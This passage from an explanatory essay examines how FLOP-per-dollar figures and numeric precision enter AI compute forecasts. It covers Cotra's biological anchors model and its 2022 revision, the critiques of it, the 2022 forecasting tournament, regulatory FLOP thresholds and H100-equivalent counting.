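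The percentages are uncertain because they come from a single batch of text at the end of each run, and the runs are short. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) followed a model with 8 billion weights for a trillion tokens and found that the ranking of methods changed early on and settled only after a long time. Short tests could reveal that a method was unstable, but not whether it would preserve accuracy in a long run. The study's best method, Mosaic, improved on NVIDIA's recipe and closed part of the gap to BF16.

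Testing a number format requires a long training run, because smaller rounding errors do not always lead to a lower loss. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, one format had smaller errors than another in all 288 comparisons of a step in the backward pass, but a run that combined the two formats ended with a loss 2% higher than a run that used only the less accurate one.

### Official counting rules

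Governments also have to decide whether a low-precision operation counts in full. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the total from weights and tokens, or from chip time, peak speed and utilization, with no adjustment for low precision. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold by every count in this section, while Behemoth would be at about 5 × 10^25 after 30 trillion tokens. American export controls apply to chips rather than training runs, and they do adjust for precision. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of dense operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), more than three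 times the main threshold of 4,800. The score stays the same across precisions only if peak speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. On the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as BF16, so the score is 1.5 times as high in 4 bits as in 16. Such scores can also affect how large the gap between restricted and unrestricted chips appears. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes to the American rules would shrink this gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

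## Cotra's biological anchors forecast, 2020 and 2022

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) predicted that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the prediction 9.5-fold, to 3.8 × 10^18. DeepSeek got about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in late 2024, which is much closer to the 2020 prediction.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, tried to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The price of computation was one of four inputs to her model. She considered this input shaky and wrote that talking to a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

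### How the model arrives at a date

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used six reference points from biology, the "anchors". One is the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and another is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons evolved. She gave the most weight to a group of three anchors for a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as the brain. For these,

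training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The horizon, Cotra's term for the seconds per data point, is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for a skill like running a long project. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median requirement is about 10^31 FLOP with the shortest horizons and 10^38 with the longest. At the 10^16 FLOP per second she assumed for the model, even 10^31 FLOP amounts to 32 million years of experience.

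The rest of the model determines when someone can pay for that much computation. The amount they can buy is FLOP per dollar times the dollars spent on the largest training run, and better algorithms reduce the amount required.

| Input | Value in 2025 | Change over time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
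| FLOP required | Depends on the anchor | Halves every 2 to 3 years | A reduction of 1 to 5 powers of ten |

In 2025, the largest run would therefore be 4 × 10^17 × 10^9 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With these inputs, Cotra calculated an 8% chance that the computation for TAI would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median date for TAI was 2050.

### The price Cotra started from

If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, 4 × 10^17 in 2025 implies 10^17 in 2020. Cotra's reference chip was the V100, and according to *Transformative AI and Compute* she assumed a utilization of about one third. A third of the tensor-core peak is 41.7 TFLOP/s. At $1.50 an hour, the price Li used for GPT-3, this gives

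41.7 × 10^12 × 3,600 ÷ 1.50 = 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

The exact match is partly luck, because Cotra later gave her V100 price as about $1 an hour. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), which compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, includes that remark. At $1 an hour, the same speed gives 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra may have rounded the V100's peak down to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would give 1.2 × 10^17. Her figures for DeepMind's AlphaStar, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for about $1 million, imply 1.3 × 10^17.

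These estimates agree to within 50%, and all of them require tensor cores.

| Speed assumed for a V100 | TFLOP/s | FLOP per dollar at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One third of FP32 peak | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| FP32 peak | 15.7 | 5.7 × 10^16 |
| Measured by OpenAI for GPT-3 | 24.6 | 8.9 × 10^16 |
| One third of tensor-core peak | 41.7 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Tensor-core peak | 125 | 4.5 × 10^17 |

If Cotra had used FP32 speeds and one-third utilization, her starting estimate would have been about one-fifth as large. Her implied 10^17 FLOP per dollar is within 12% of the figure calculated from GPT-3's measured speed and her price, so it was a realistic estimate of achieved 16-bit computation on rented chips.

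The price was less certain than the speed. Cloudmaven lists V100s at $2.95 to $3.06 an hour on demand from the three largest cloud providers, and at 61 to 93 cents for interruptible jobs. Cotra's $1 an hour is just above the interruptible rates. Owning the chip was cheaper still. At the illustrative purchase price of $10,000 and three years of use, a V100 running at one third of its tensor-core peak delivers 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so an owner in 2020 already got almost exactly what Cotra predicted for 2025.

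### What a FLOP means for a brain

Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power comes from a 2020 report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith's median estimate for running one type of brain model was about 10^15 FLOP/s, and he warned against treating it as the single amount "equivalent" to a brain. Cotra multiplied his figure by ten to allow for the shortcomings of neural networks as of 2020.

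The number of bits per operation isn't obvious when a brain's computation is estimated in FLOP/s. Cotra cites Carlsmith's figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each carrying a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If simulating a signal takes one operation, 10^15 FLOP/s is near the top of that range, but the calculation doesn't depend on how precise each operation has to be.

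Carlsmith compares his estimates with two real computers, using speeds at different precisions. He puts a V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000 and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion. A V100 comes near 10^14 FLOP/s only at the theoretical peak of its tensor cores, with 16-bit inputs. Fugaku's figure matches its measured speed on Linpack, which requires 64-bit arithmetic. The mismatch did not matter, because Carlsmith only wanted to show that existing computers covered the estimates he found most plausible.

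A 16-bit price is the natural one to use in Cotra's model, even though the model multiplies that price by a quantity based on the brain. She is pricing the operations of an artificial network, which engineers would train at whatever precision worked best. The brain estimate only determines the network's size. Cotra also took the relation between size and training data from existing networks, and the large ones already trained mostly in 16 bits.

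Counting conventions still affect the estimate, and the model amplifies their effect. Cotra derives the number of weights by dividing FLOP per second by about 30, and assumes that the amount of training data grows as the number of weights to the power of 0.8. Counting each signal at a synapse as two FLOP (a multiply-add) instead of one doubles both the network's estimated computation per second and its number of weights, so it needs 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as much data. The training requirement therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.74 ≈ 3.5. Under newer findings discussed in the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, data should grow in direct proportion to the number of weights, which raises the factor to 4.

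A twofold error in the hardware price changes the result by only a factor of two, so errors on the brain's side of the calculation deserve more attention, though they are still small compared with the disagreement about the brain's computing power.

### Did Cotra count lower precision twice?

Cotra supported her price forecast with a list of possible improvements over the next 20 years or so, which Heim summarizes in *Transformative AI and Compute*. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3. Chip designs specialised for deep learning contribute a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 come from designs that change less often, which lets manufacturers spread their research costs over more chips, sell them at lower prices and exploit economies of scale. Together,

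3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

The factor of 6 includes a gain from lower precision. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expects a factor of about 2 from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic and a factor of about 3 from cheaper communication. She says communication accounts for 70–80% of a GPU's cost.

Cotra's starting price was for 16-bit operations, and she counted only the step from 16 to 8 bits as a future gain, so she did not count the precision gain twice. A forecaster who used her list of future gains but started from an FP32 price would leave out the eightfold gain from tensor cores.

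The case that Cotra counted better utilization twice is stronger. She expected designs with more local memory to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, which would also raise utilization. In 2022 she raised the utilization assumed in the starting price to about 50% but apparently kept the halving time of 2.5 years. If the higher utilization came partly from better communication, the new price already included some of the expected factor of 3. The overlap is at most a factor of 1.5.

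The list also implies slower progress than the forecast it supports. A 144-fold gain in 20 years is one doubling every 2.8 years, whereas the forecast's doubling every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold gain. Without the factor of 2 for 8-bit numbers, the gain is 72-fold and the doubling time is 3.2 years.

As with Bergal's tensor-core trend, part of the annual rate comes from a one-time change. Cotra expected specialised chips to bring a one-off improvement within 5 to 10 years, which was about right for 8-bit training. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, thinks FP8 is now probably the main format for training the largest models. But DeepSeek's and Meta's speeds suggest developers have realised only part of the twofold gain. Training in 4 bits, which was not on Cotra's list, could add to that gain.

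### Three corrections in 2022

Cotra gave three reasons for raising her 2025 figure. Her reference chip had been the V100, although the A100 was 2 to 3 times as powerful. She had used rental prices, although big companies paid 2 to 3 times less. And she had assumed one-third utilization, although developers had since reached about 50%, which is 1.5 times as much. With the middle of each range,

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

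That is almost exactly the 9.5-fold increase she made. The ends of the ranges give factors of 6 and 13.5. Only the last and smallest correction concerns utilization.

The correction for bulk prices has good support. Dividing $1 an hour by 2 to 3 gives 33 to 50 cents, and the two studies of GPT-3's cost that amortized its hardware estimated 51 and 52 cents an hour for a V100.

The assumed utilization of 50% was optimistic. FLOP requirements like Cotra's don't include recomputation, so the 50% should be compared with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), and even PaLM had reached an MFU of only 46.2%. Most large runs since then have also stayed below 50%.

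The A100 correction is the most questionable of the three. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit peaks, 312 to 125 TFLOP/s, so it doesn't mix precisions. But the input is speed per dollar, which rises by that factor only if an A100 costs no more per hour than a V100. The revised figure for 2025 implies 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. At 50% utilization, an A100 performs 5.6 × 10^17 operations an hour, so it would have had to cost 59 cents an hour to match that figure. By Cottier and colleagues' method, a new V100 with its share of server and network cost about 88 cents an hour. The A100 is unlikely to have been a third cheaper than the V100 at its launch.

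Cotra had already used the A100 in 2020 as evidence for a faster trend. A technical adviser had told her that the new chip was more consistent with a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years than every 3.5. In 2022 she also used the chip to raise the starting level. Using it for both assumes that progress after the A100 will be as fast as the jump that led to it, though this isn't strictly double counting.

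### What a 9.5-fold change is worth in years

At one doubling every 2.5 years, a 9.5-fold gain takes

log₂(9.5) × 2.5 = 3.25 × 2.5 ≈ 8.1 years

The forecast date moves much less than this because spending and algorithms are improving at the same time. If spending doubles every 2 years and algorithms halve the requirement every 3, the number of doublings per year is

1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23

and a 9.5-fold change is worth 3.25 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 2.6 years. Algorithms that halve the requirement every 2 years reduce this to 2.3 years. Hadshar lists slower values for Cotra's inputs, 2.5 years for spending and up to 3.5 for algorithms, and with those it is 3.0 years.

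These numbers apply only while spending is growing quickly. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2042. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Total growth then slows to 0.78 doublings a year, so each correction shifts the forecast by more time.

| Change | Factor | Years, hardware progress alone | Years, before about 2042 | Years, after about 2042 |
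|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% utilization instead of one third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A100 instead of V100 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Bulk prices instead of rental prices | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Cotra's whole revision | 9.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit peak | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Tensor-core instead of FP32 peak on a V100 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The calculation is approximate because growth in Cotra's model slows gradually as it nears each limit. The revision also has no effect once hardware reaches the limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar from both starting prices. At a steady growth rate, hardware reaches that limit in 2078 from her first price and in 2070 from her second, so the starting price makes no difference from 2078 on.

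Cotra's median forecast moved ten years earlier, from 2050 to 2040. The hardware revision should account for about four of those years, or a little over three if algorithms improve at the faster rate, because the model's median, about 2052, comes after spending has reached its limit. The change in utilization alone accounts for well under one year.

The rest of the update has other causes. Cotra lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, gave more weight to short-horizon training, and had seen faster progress in AI than she expected. She now gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Some considerations pointed toward later dates, including possible regulation. After a fall in technology shares, she also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely. If spending in 2025 were only half of what she had assumed, that would cancel a factor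 of 2 from the 9.5.

Going from the shortest horizons to the longest delays the date when a run becomes affordable by more than 25 years, while the price revision moves it by only about three or four. With the growth rates above, a run of 10^31 FLOP (her median for the shortest horizons) becomes affordable in about 2037 at the 2020 price and 2034 at the 2022 price. A run of 10^38 FLOP, for the longest, becomes affordable in about 2064 at the 2020 price and 2060 at the 2022 price.

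### Barnett's objection

In 2022 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's price forecast was too optimistic. He cited a series from the Median Group, a small research organisation, in which the price of computation had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. He also noted that the performance of the 500 fastest supercomputers had been growing more slowly than before.

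Cotra knew about the slowdown and put the recent doubling time at 3 to 4 years. She agreed that the recent trend was probably more informative than older data. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, so she didn't want to extrapolate ten slow years over many decades. The A100 was her other reason for optimism. Barnett found her historical argument weak and the argument from a single chip even weaker. He gave only a 20% chance that a robustly faster price decline would begin within 20 years and last another 30.

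From 2025 to 2050, FLOP per dollar grows about 1,020-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and 140-fold if it doubles every 3.5. The slower trend makes FLOP per dollar in 2050 about one-seventh as high. Making up the difference takes a little over four years at the growth rate that would apply by then. The effect is about as large as that of Cotra's 2022 revision, but in the opposite direction.

A commenter replied that Barnett's series measured the wrong thing, because the price of computation in general might halve every 3.5 years while specialised chips, better networks and lower precision could make AI computation get cheaper faster, perhaps for another ten years. Heim added that such charts usually rely on data-sheet peaks or on a particular benchmark, and neither translates directly into speed on AI workloads. He thought that faster connections between chips could keep achieved speeds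 growing, and gave the example of the research group EleutherAI, which had named these connections as the bottleneck when it trained its GPT-NeoX-20B model.

Another commenter argued that progress might be even slower because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. He calculated that if the 3.5-year trend depended on ever larger factories, holding their share of the economy constant would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 years. Someone replied that the factories' output had grown along with their cost, keeping the cost per chip fairly stable.

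Later data support both Cotra's and Barnett's doubling times, depending on whether the data include tensor cores. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, FP32 speed per dollar doubles every 2.07 years for GPUs commonly used for machine learning, but every 2.95 years for the best GPUs of each period. Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rate for 16-bit speed implies a doubling every 2.0 years, or every 3.6 to 4.4 years without tensor cores. Barnett's 3.5 years is close to the rate without gains from specialized circuits such as tensor cores. Cotra's 2.5 years is a reasonable forecast if such gains continue more slowly, though they can't all come from lower numeric precision.

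Barnett mainly objected to Cotra's use of a single number for the price trend, rather than to the rate she chose. She had also used single numbers for spending and algorithms, so the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about any of the three. He thought that including this uncertainty would give a wider range of dates and, with slower hardware progress, a later median. A commenter pointed out that a wider range also makes very early dates more likely.

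### The two forecasts and actual prices

DeepSeek's 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar was about 1.5 times Cotra's first forecast for 2025 and about a sixth of her second. Cotra's forecasts are in 2020 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 2020 and DeepSeek's training run. In 2020 dollars, DeepSeek's figure was about 7.5 × 10^17, nearly twice the first forecast and about a fifth of the second.

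The $2 an hour behind this figure is an assumed rent, so a large company might have done better. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* estimates that an owner who rents out H100s by the hour should expect a loss if the rent starts below $1.65, assuming it halves over five years. Here are both forecasts against an H100 at different speeds and prices:

| Speed assumed | TFLOP/s | Dollars per hour | FLOP per dollar | Multiple of 2020 forecast | Multiple of 2022 forecast |
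|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved by DeepSeek, without attention | 343 | 2.00 | 6.2 × 10^17 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Half of BF16 peak | 495 | 2.00 | 8.9 × 10^17 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Half of BF16 peak | 495 | 1.65 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| Half of FP8 peak | 990 | 1.65 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 5.4 | 0.57 |
| FP8 peak | 1,979 | 2.00 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 8.9 | 0.94 |

The 2022 forecast looks accurate only when compared with the theoretical 8-bit peak on a data sheet, although Cotra meant it to account for 50% utilization. Compared with DeepSeek's training run, it was too optimistic by a factor of six.

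Utilization explains little of that gap. DeepSeek achieved 35% of the BF16 peak instead of 50%, a factor of 1.4. Most of the rest comes from the price. Cotra assumed that big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, but by the time H100s rented for $2 an hour, there was much less room for a discount. A newer chip doesn't close the gap either. Beam's developers achieved 470 TFLOP/s on each B300, so the chip would have to cost 45 cents an hour to reach 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

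Hadshar came to a different conclusion in 2023, writing that, based on an Epoch AI estimate, Cotra's 2022 forecast was already inaccurate but was certain to prove closer than the tournament's lower one. This makes sense only if FLOP per dollar had already risen above 3.8 × 10^18. Even at its BF16 peak, an H100 reaches that level only if it costs less than 94 cents an hour, so the estimate must have combined peak speed with the cost of owning the hardware, or used a lower precision.

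Prices also don't fall every year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips. If the chip ran at the same speed as before, a dollar spent renting an H100 then bought 29% fewer operations.

None of these differences did as much damage to the forecast as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the input on which she had spent the least time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that she was close on the growth of FLOP per dollar and of spending. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual gain at 200%, or a factor of 3. Over five years, that adds up to an error of

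(3.0 ÷ 1.3)^5 ≈ 65

which is far larger than the gap between her two price forecasts. Faster algorithmic progress also reduces the importance of the price. The retrospective puts the growth of effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, Cotra's 9.5-fold revision is worth less than one year.

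## The 2022 forecasting tournament and later compute-based forecasts

In 2022, while Cotra was revising her forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Among many other things, they forecast how cheap computation would become. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

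Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, and the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. For one input, the price of computation, the superforecasters' median was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for the end of 2024, with a range of 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18. Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was more than five times that median.

### What the price question left open

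The tournament asked forecasters to predict the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS with a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They had to use the chip's retail price at release, which rules out rental prices and bulk discounts. But the question doesn't specify a precision, or whether the processor has to reach its rated speed on real workloads. Hadshar writes that further reductions in precision were not relevant to the question, so the organizers apparently intended a fixed format.

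In practice, forecasters seem to have taken their conventions from a Wikipedia article, because the question's description referred to it. One team complained that many forecasters had used only this article, which was out of date and did not cover data-centre chips such as the H100. By its count, five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data, and most had predicted future prices higher than those chips had already reached. Another team mentioned "erroneous inputs". Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that Hadshar used, so a few forecasts based on bad inputs could shift the median.

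Wikipedia's prices were a poor starting point even when they were current. AI Impacts had examined an older version of the list and found that it seemed to mix theoretical peaks with measured speeds, and had trouble verifying at least one of the few entries it checked. On the article's discussion page, a reader objected that the table rounded prices to whole cents. Two game consoles with clearly different speeds were both listed at 4 cents per GFLOPS, and the cheapest hardware had reached 1 cent. A price rounded to 1 cent can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 cents, a threefold range.

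An earlier Metaculus question of this kind, *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing* (2018), drew 47 forecasters. Their median forecast was 26.5, presumably in dollars, which is equivalent to 2.65 cents per GFLOPS. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

Some tournament teams also discussed factors that the question excluded. One argued that electricity, data centres and researchers' salaries cost more than the hardware. Another suspected that processors' FLOP rates might stop rising while better memory kept making them faster, so that an "effective FLOP rate" might become the more useful measure. Such memory improvements would raise utilization, which a forecast of dollars per GFLOPS does not measure.

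### How long does the processor run?

A price per GFLOPS becomes an amount of computation per dollar only with an assumed lifetime:

FLOP per dollar = 10^9 × seconds of use ÷ price of one GFLOPS

Hadshar says only that the conversion is from petaflop/s-days to FLOP per dollar. At 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a petaflop/s-day costs $123. The table shows the hardware price that each figure implies for different lifetimes, assuming continuous use at the quoted speed. It includes the Epoch AI estimate that Hadshar used to judge the forecasts.

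| Figure | FLOP per dollar | Cents per GFLOPS, 1 year of use | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, highest price | 3.6 × 10^17 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| Tournament, median | 7 × 10^17 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Tournament, lowest price | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI's estimate, 2023 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The median is close to the 4 cents that Wikipedia listed for the consoles if we assume one year of use. With three years, the superforecasters would have expected the cheapest processor of 2024 to cost more than three times as much per GFLOPS as a console already on sale. A lifetime of about a year is therefore the more natural reading, though several forecasters had bad data. If Epoch AI's estimate assumes two or three years, the difference in lifetime alone accounts for a factor of 2 or 3 in the gap between the two figures.

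Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the tournament's figure and Cotra's to the discount that big companies get, a factor of 2 to 3. This explanation is doubtful because Cotra applied the discount to cloud rents, while the tournament question was about purchase price, and buying a V100 was already much cheaper than renting one.

### Were both forecasts already wrong in 2023?

Hadshar judged that both forecasts were already inaccurate and that Cotra's 2022 forecast was certain to end up closer. These judgments follow if the true value had already passed both forecasts and could only rise, so they depend on how that value is measured.

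The point of comparison was Epoch AI's estimate of the highest GPU price-performance. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post whose author worked with the tournament's organizers but wrote in a personal capacity, puts this estimate at 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The post extends it to about 6 × 10^18 for 2025 by adding 0.1 orders of magnitude per year. Epoch AI had found almost exactly that rate for the best GPU of each month at its FP32 peak, so the estimate probably describes a cheap card at its FP32 peak. With the two-year lifetime from Epoch AI's 2023 cost study, the 4.2 × 10^18 figure implies a price of 1.5 cents per GFLOPS. That is about half of what AMD's RX 580 cost per GFLOPS in 2017, a plausible improvement over six years.

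By this standard, hardware already on sale before the tournament began exceeded the tournament's median forecast for 2024. An RX 580 running at its peak speed for two years delivers 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly three times that forecast.

Cotra's forecast can't be judged this way because it already allowed for 50% utilization. At the same utilization, Epoch AI's estimate falls to 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, below her forecast of 3.8 × 10^18. Her forecast was also for training large models, and gaming cards are poorly equipped to work together on that. DeepSeek's 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, achieved on rented H800s in late 2024, is a better test of her forecast.

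| Forecast | Multiple of Epoch AI's 2023 estimate | Multiple of DeepSeek's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Tournament median | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 0.90 | 6.1 |

Cotra's revised forecast nearly matches a card's peak speed, while the tournament's nearly matches DeepSeek's actual training run. On the other measure, Cotra's is six times too high and the tournament's is six times too low. Adjusting DeepSeek's result to 2021 dollars raises it to about 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is even closer to the tournament's forecast. That match is mostly luck, since the superforecasters were not predicting achieved speeds on rented chips and many had started from obsolete prices.

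The organizers have since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended current trends, and they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. For the price question, such a rule would have needed a starting price, so its accuracy, too, would have depended largely on which table was used.

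### Why the median moved to 2090

The 2050 median comes from Cotra's 2020 inputs, which started at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' starting price was more favourable and would by itself have moved the date about a year earlier, so it did not cause the 40-year delay.

They forecast much slower growth in computation per dollar, expecting its price to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5. By 2050, a dollar buys about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP on their figures and 4.1 × 10^20 on Cotra's, a sevenfold difference. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, making up that difference would take four or five years.

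Spending mattered far more. The superforecasters put the most expensive training run at $35 million in 2024 and expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which gives about $300 million in 2050. Cotra's model, in which spending has reached its limit of 1% of GDP by then, gives roughly $460 billion, about 1,500 times as much. The superforecasters also expected faster algorithmic progress, with computing requirements halving every 1.6 years, which offsets part of the difference. Hadshar also identifies the growth of spending as the largest source of disagreement, followed by the growth of price-performance.

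| Superforecasters' inputs | Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 32% | About 2065 |
| Median | 20% | About 2090 |
| Most conservative | 7% | After 2100 |

With Cotra's own inputs, the chance is 46%. The superforecasters did not give any of these dates themselves. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability for transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. They probably rejected the model's assumptions about how much computation is needed.

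Some older cost estimates directly influenced the spending forecasts. One team cited the $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 from Li's blog post as evidence that costs had fallen behind the trend. It also cited AI Impacts for Carey's argument that the trend would reach $200 billion within five or six years of 2018 and could not last. Another team believed that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, with DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM both in that range. Such comparisons are unreliable, because estimates for the closely related AlphaGo Zero range from $5 million to $35 million. GPT-4 had probably cost about $40 million by March 2023, so the forecast for the end of 2024 was already too low.

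The price trend also matters less in a model with a lower computing requirement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with a 2023 model from Epoch AI. This model replaces Cotra's biological anchors with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate an AI system's performance to the computation used to train it. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend historical trends, the median date is 2036.

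### An H100 at 4,000 TFLOP/s

Forecasters who estimate compute from the number of chips in the world, rather than from their prices, still have to assume a speed for each chip. A 2023 estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum put the combined speed of the world's AI hardware at about 10^22 FLOP/s. It rated an H100 at 4,000 TFLOP/s, close to the chip's peak of 3,958 TFLOP/s for FP8 with sparsity. In the comments, the estimate's author guessed that the true speed was less than half of that.

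Meta achieved 400 TFLOP/s per H100 when training Llama 3 405B, about a tenth of the estimate's figure. A commenter had multiplied 10^22 FLOP/s by 10^7 seconds, nearly four months, and concluded that somebody with enough money could do a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If the estimate overrated all the hardware to the same degree, the result should be 10^28 FLOP. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, as Epoch AI says they have recently, this error equals about a year and a half of growth.

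The author's larger objection was that nobody could gather all those chips for one run. The author thought a single actor could get about 10^20 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the total, so who controlled the hardware mattered ten times as much as which speed was used.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the world's stock grows from 4 million to 100 million H100e, while the total cost of owning one H100e falls from $50,000 to $15,000. If the forecast's five columns are a year apart, the cost falls by a factor of 1.35 a year. This factor equals the yearly improvement in chip efficiency that the forecast takes from Epoch AI.

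The forecast lists chip speeds of 1, 2.5 and 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The first is the H100's 16-bit peak without sparsity, so an H100e represents a theoretical peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Using this figure avoids the fourfold exaggeration in the forum estimate. It doesn't account for utilization, but this matters little when forecasters compare one stock of chips with another, because any loss of speed common to all the chips cancels out.

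The unit becomes unreliable when a new chip improves more in one format than in another. The B300, NVIDIA's chip of 2025, can count as anything from 1.2 to 6.8 H100s:

| Basis of comparison | H100 (TFLOP/s) | B300 (TFLOP/s) | H100e per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Peak in the fastest format, without sparsity | 1,979 (FP8) | About 13,500 (FP4) | 6.8 |
| Achieved in Llama 3 405B and Beam | 400 | About 470 | 1.2 |

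The last row makes the B300 look weaker than it is, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3 405B is a dense one. The ratio is 1.4 when the comparison is with DeepSeek's 343 TFLOP/s, which is also for a mixture-of-experts model. Even so, a forecaster who converts B300s at their 16-bit peak may overestimate how much training they do today. If developers learn to train reliably in 4 bits, the same conversion could underestimate it.

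Epoch AI's hardware dataset, which Our World in Data's *GPU price performance* (2026) draws on, has the data for any of these conversions. It lists prices and separate speeds for FP64, FP32, FP16, 8-bit integers and other formats. An H100e figure calculated from it is well defined only if the author states which format's speeds they used.

Comparing the AI Futures Project's costs with Cotra's forecast requires assuming a hardware lifetime and a utilization rate. With three years of use at 40% of the 16-bit peak, $50,000 per H100e gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and $15,000 gives 2.5 × 10^18. Even at $15,000, the project's lowest cost, a dollar would therefore buy less computation than Cotra predicted in 2022 for 2025. At peak speed, $15,000 would give 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, well above her figure.

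### Davidson's model and Crox's comparison

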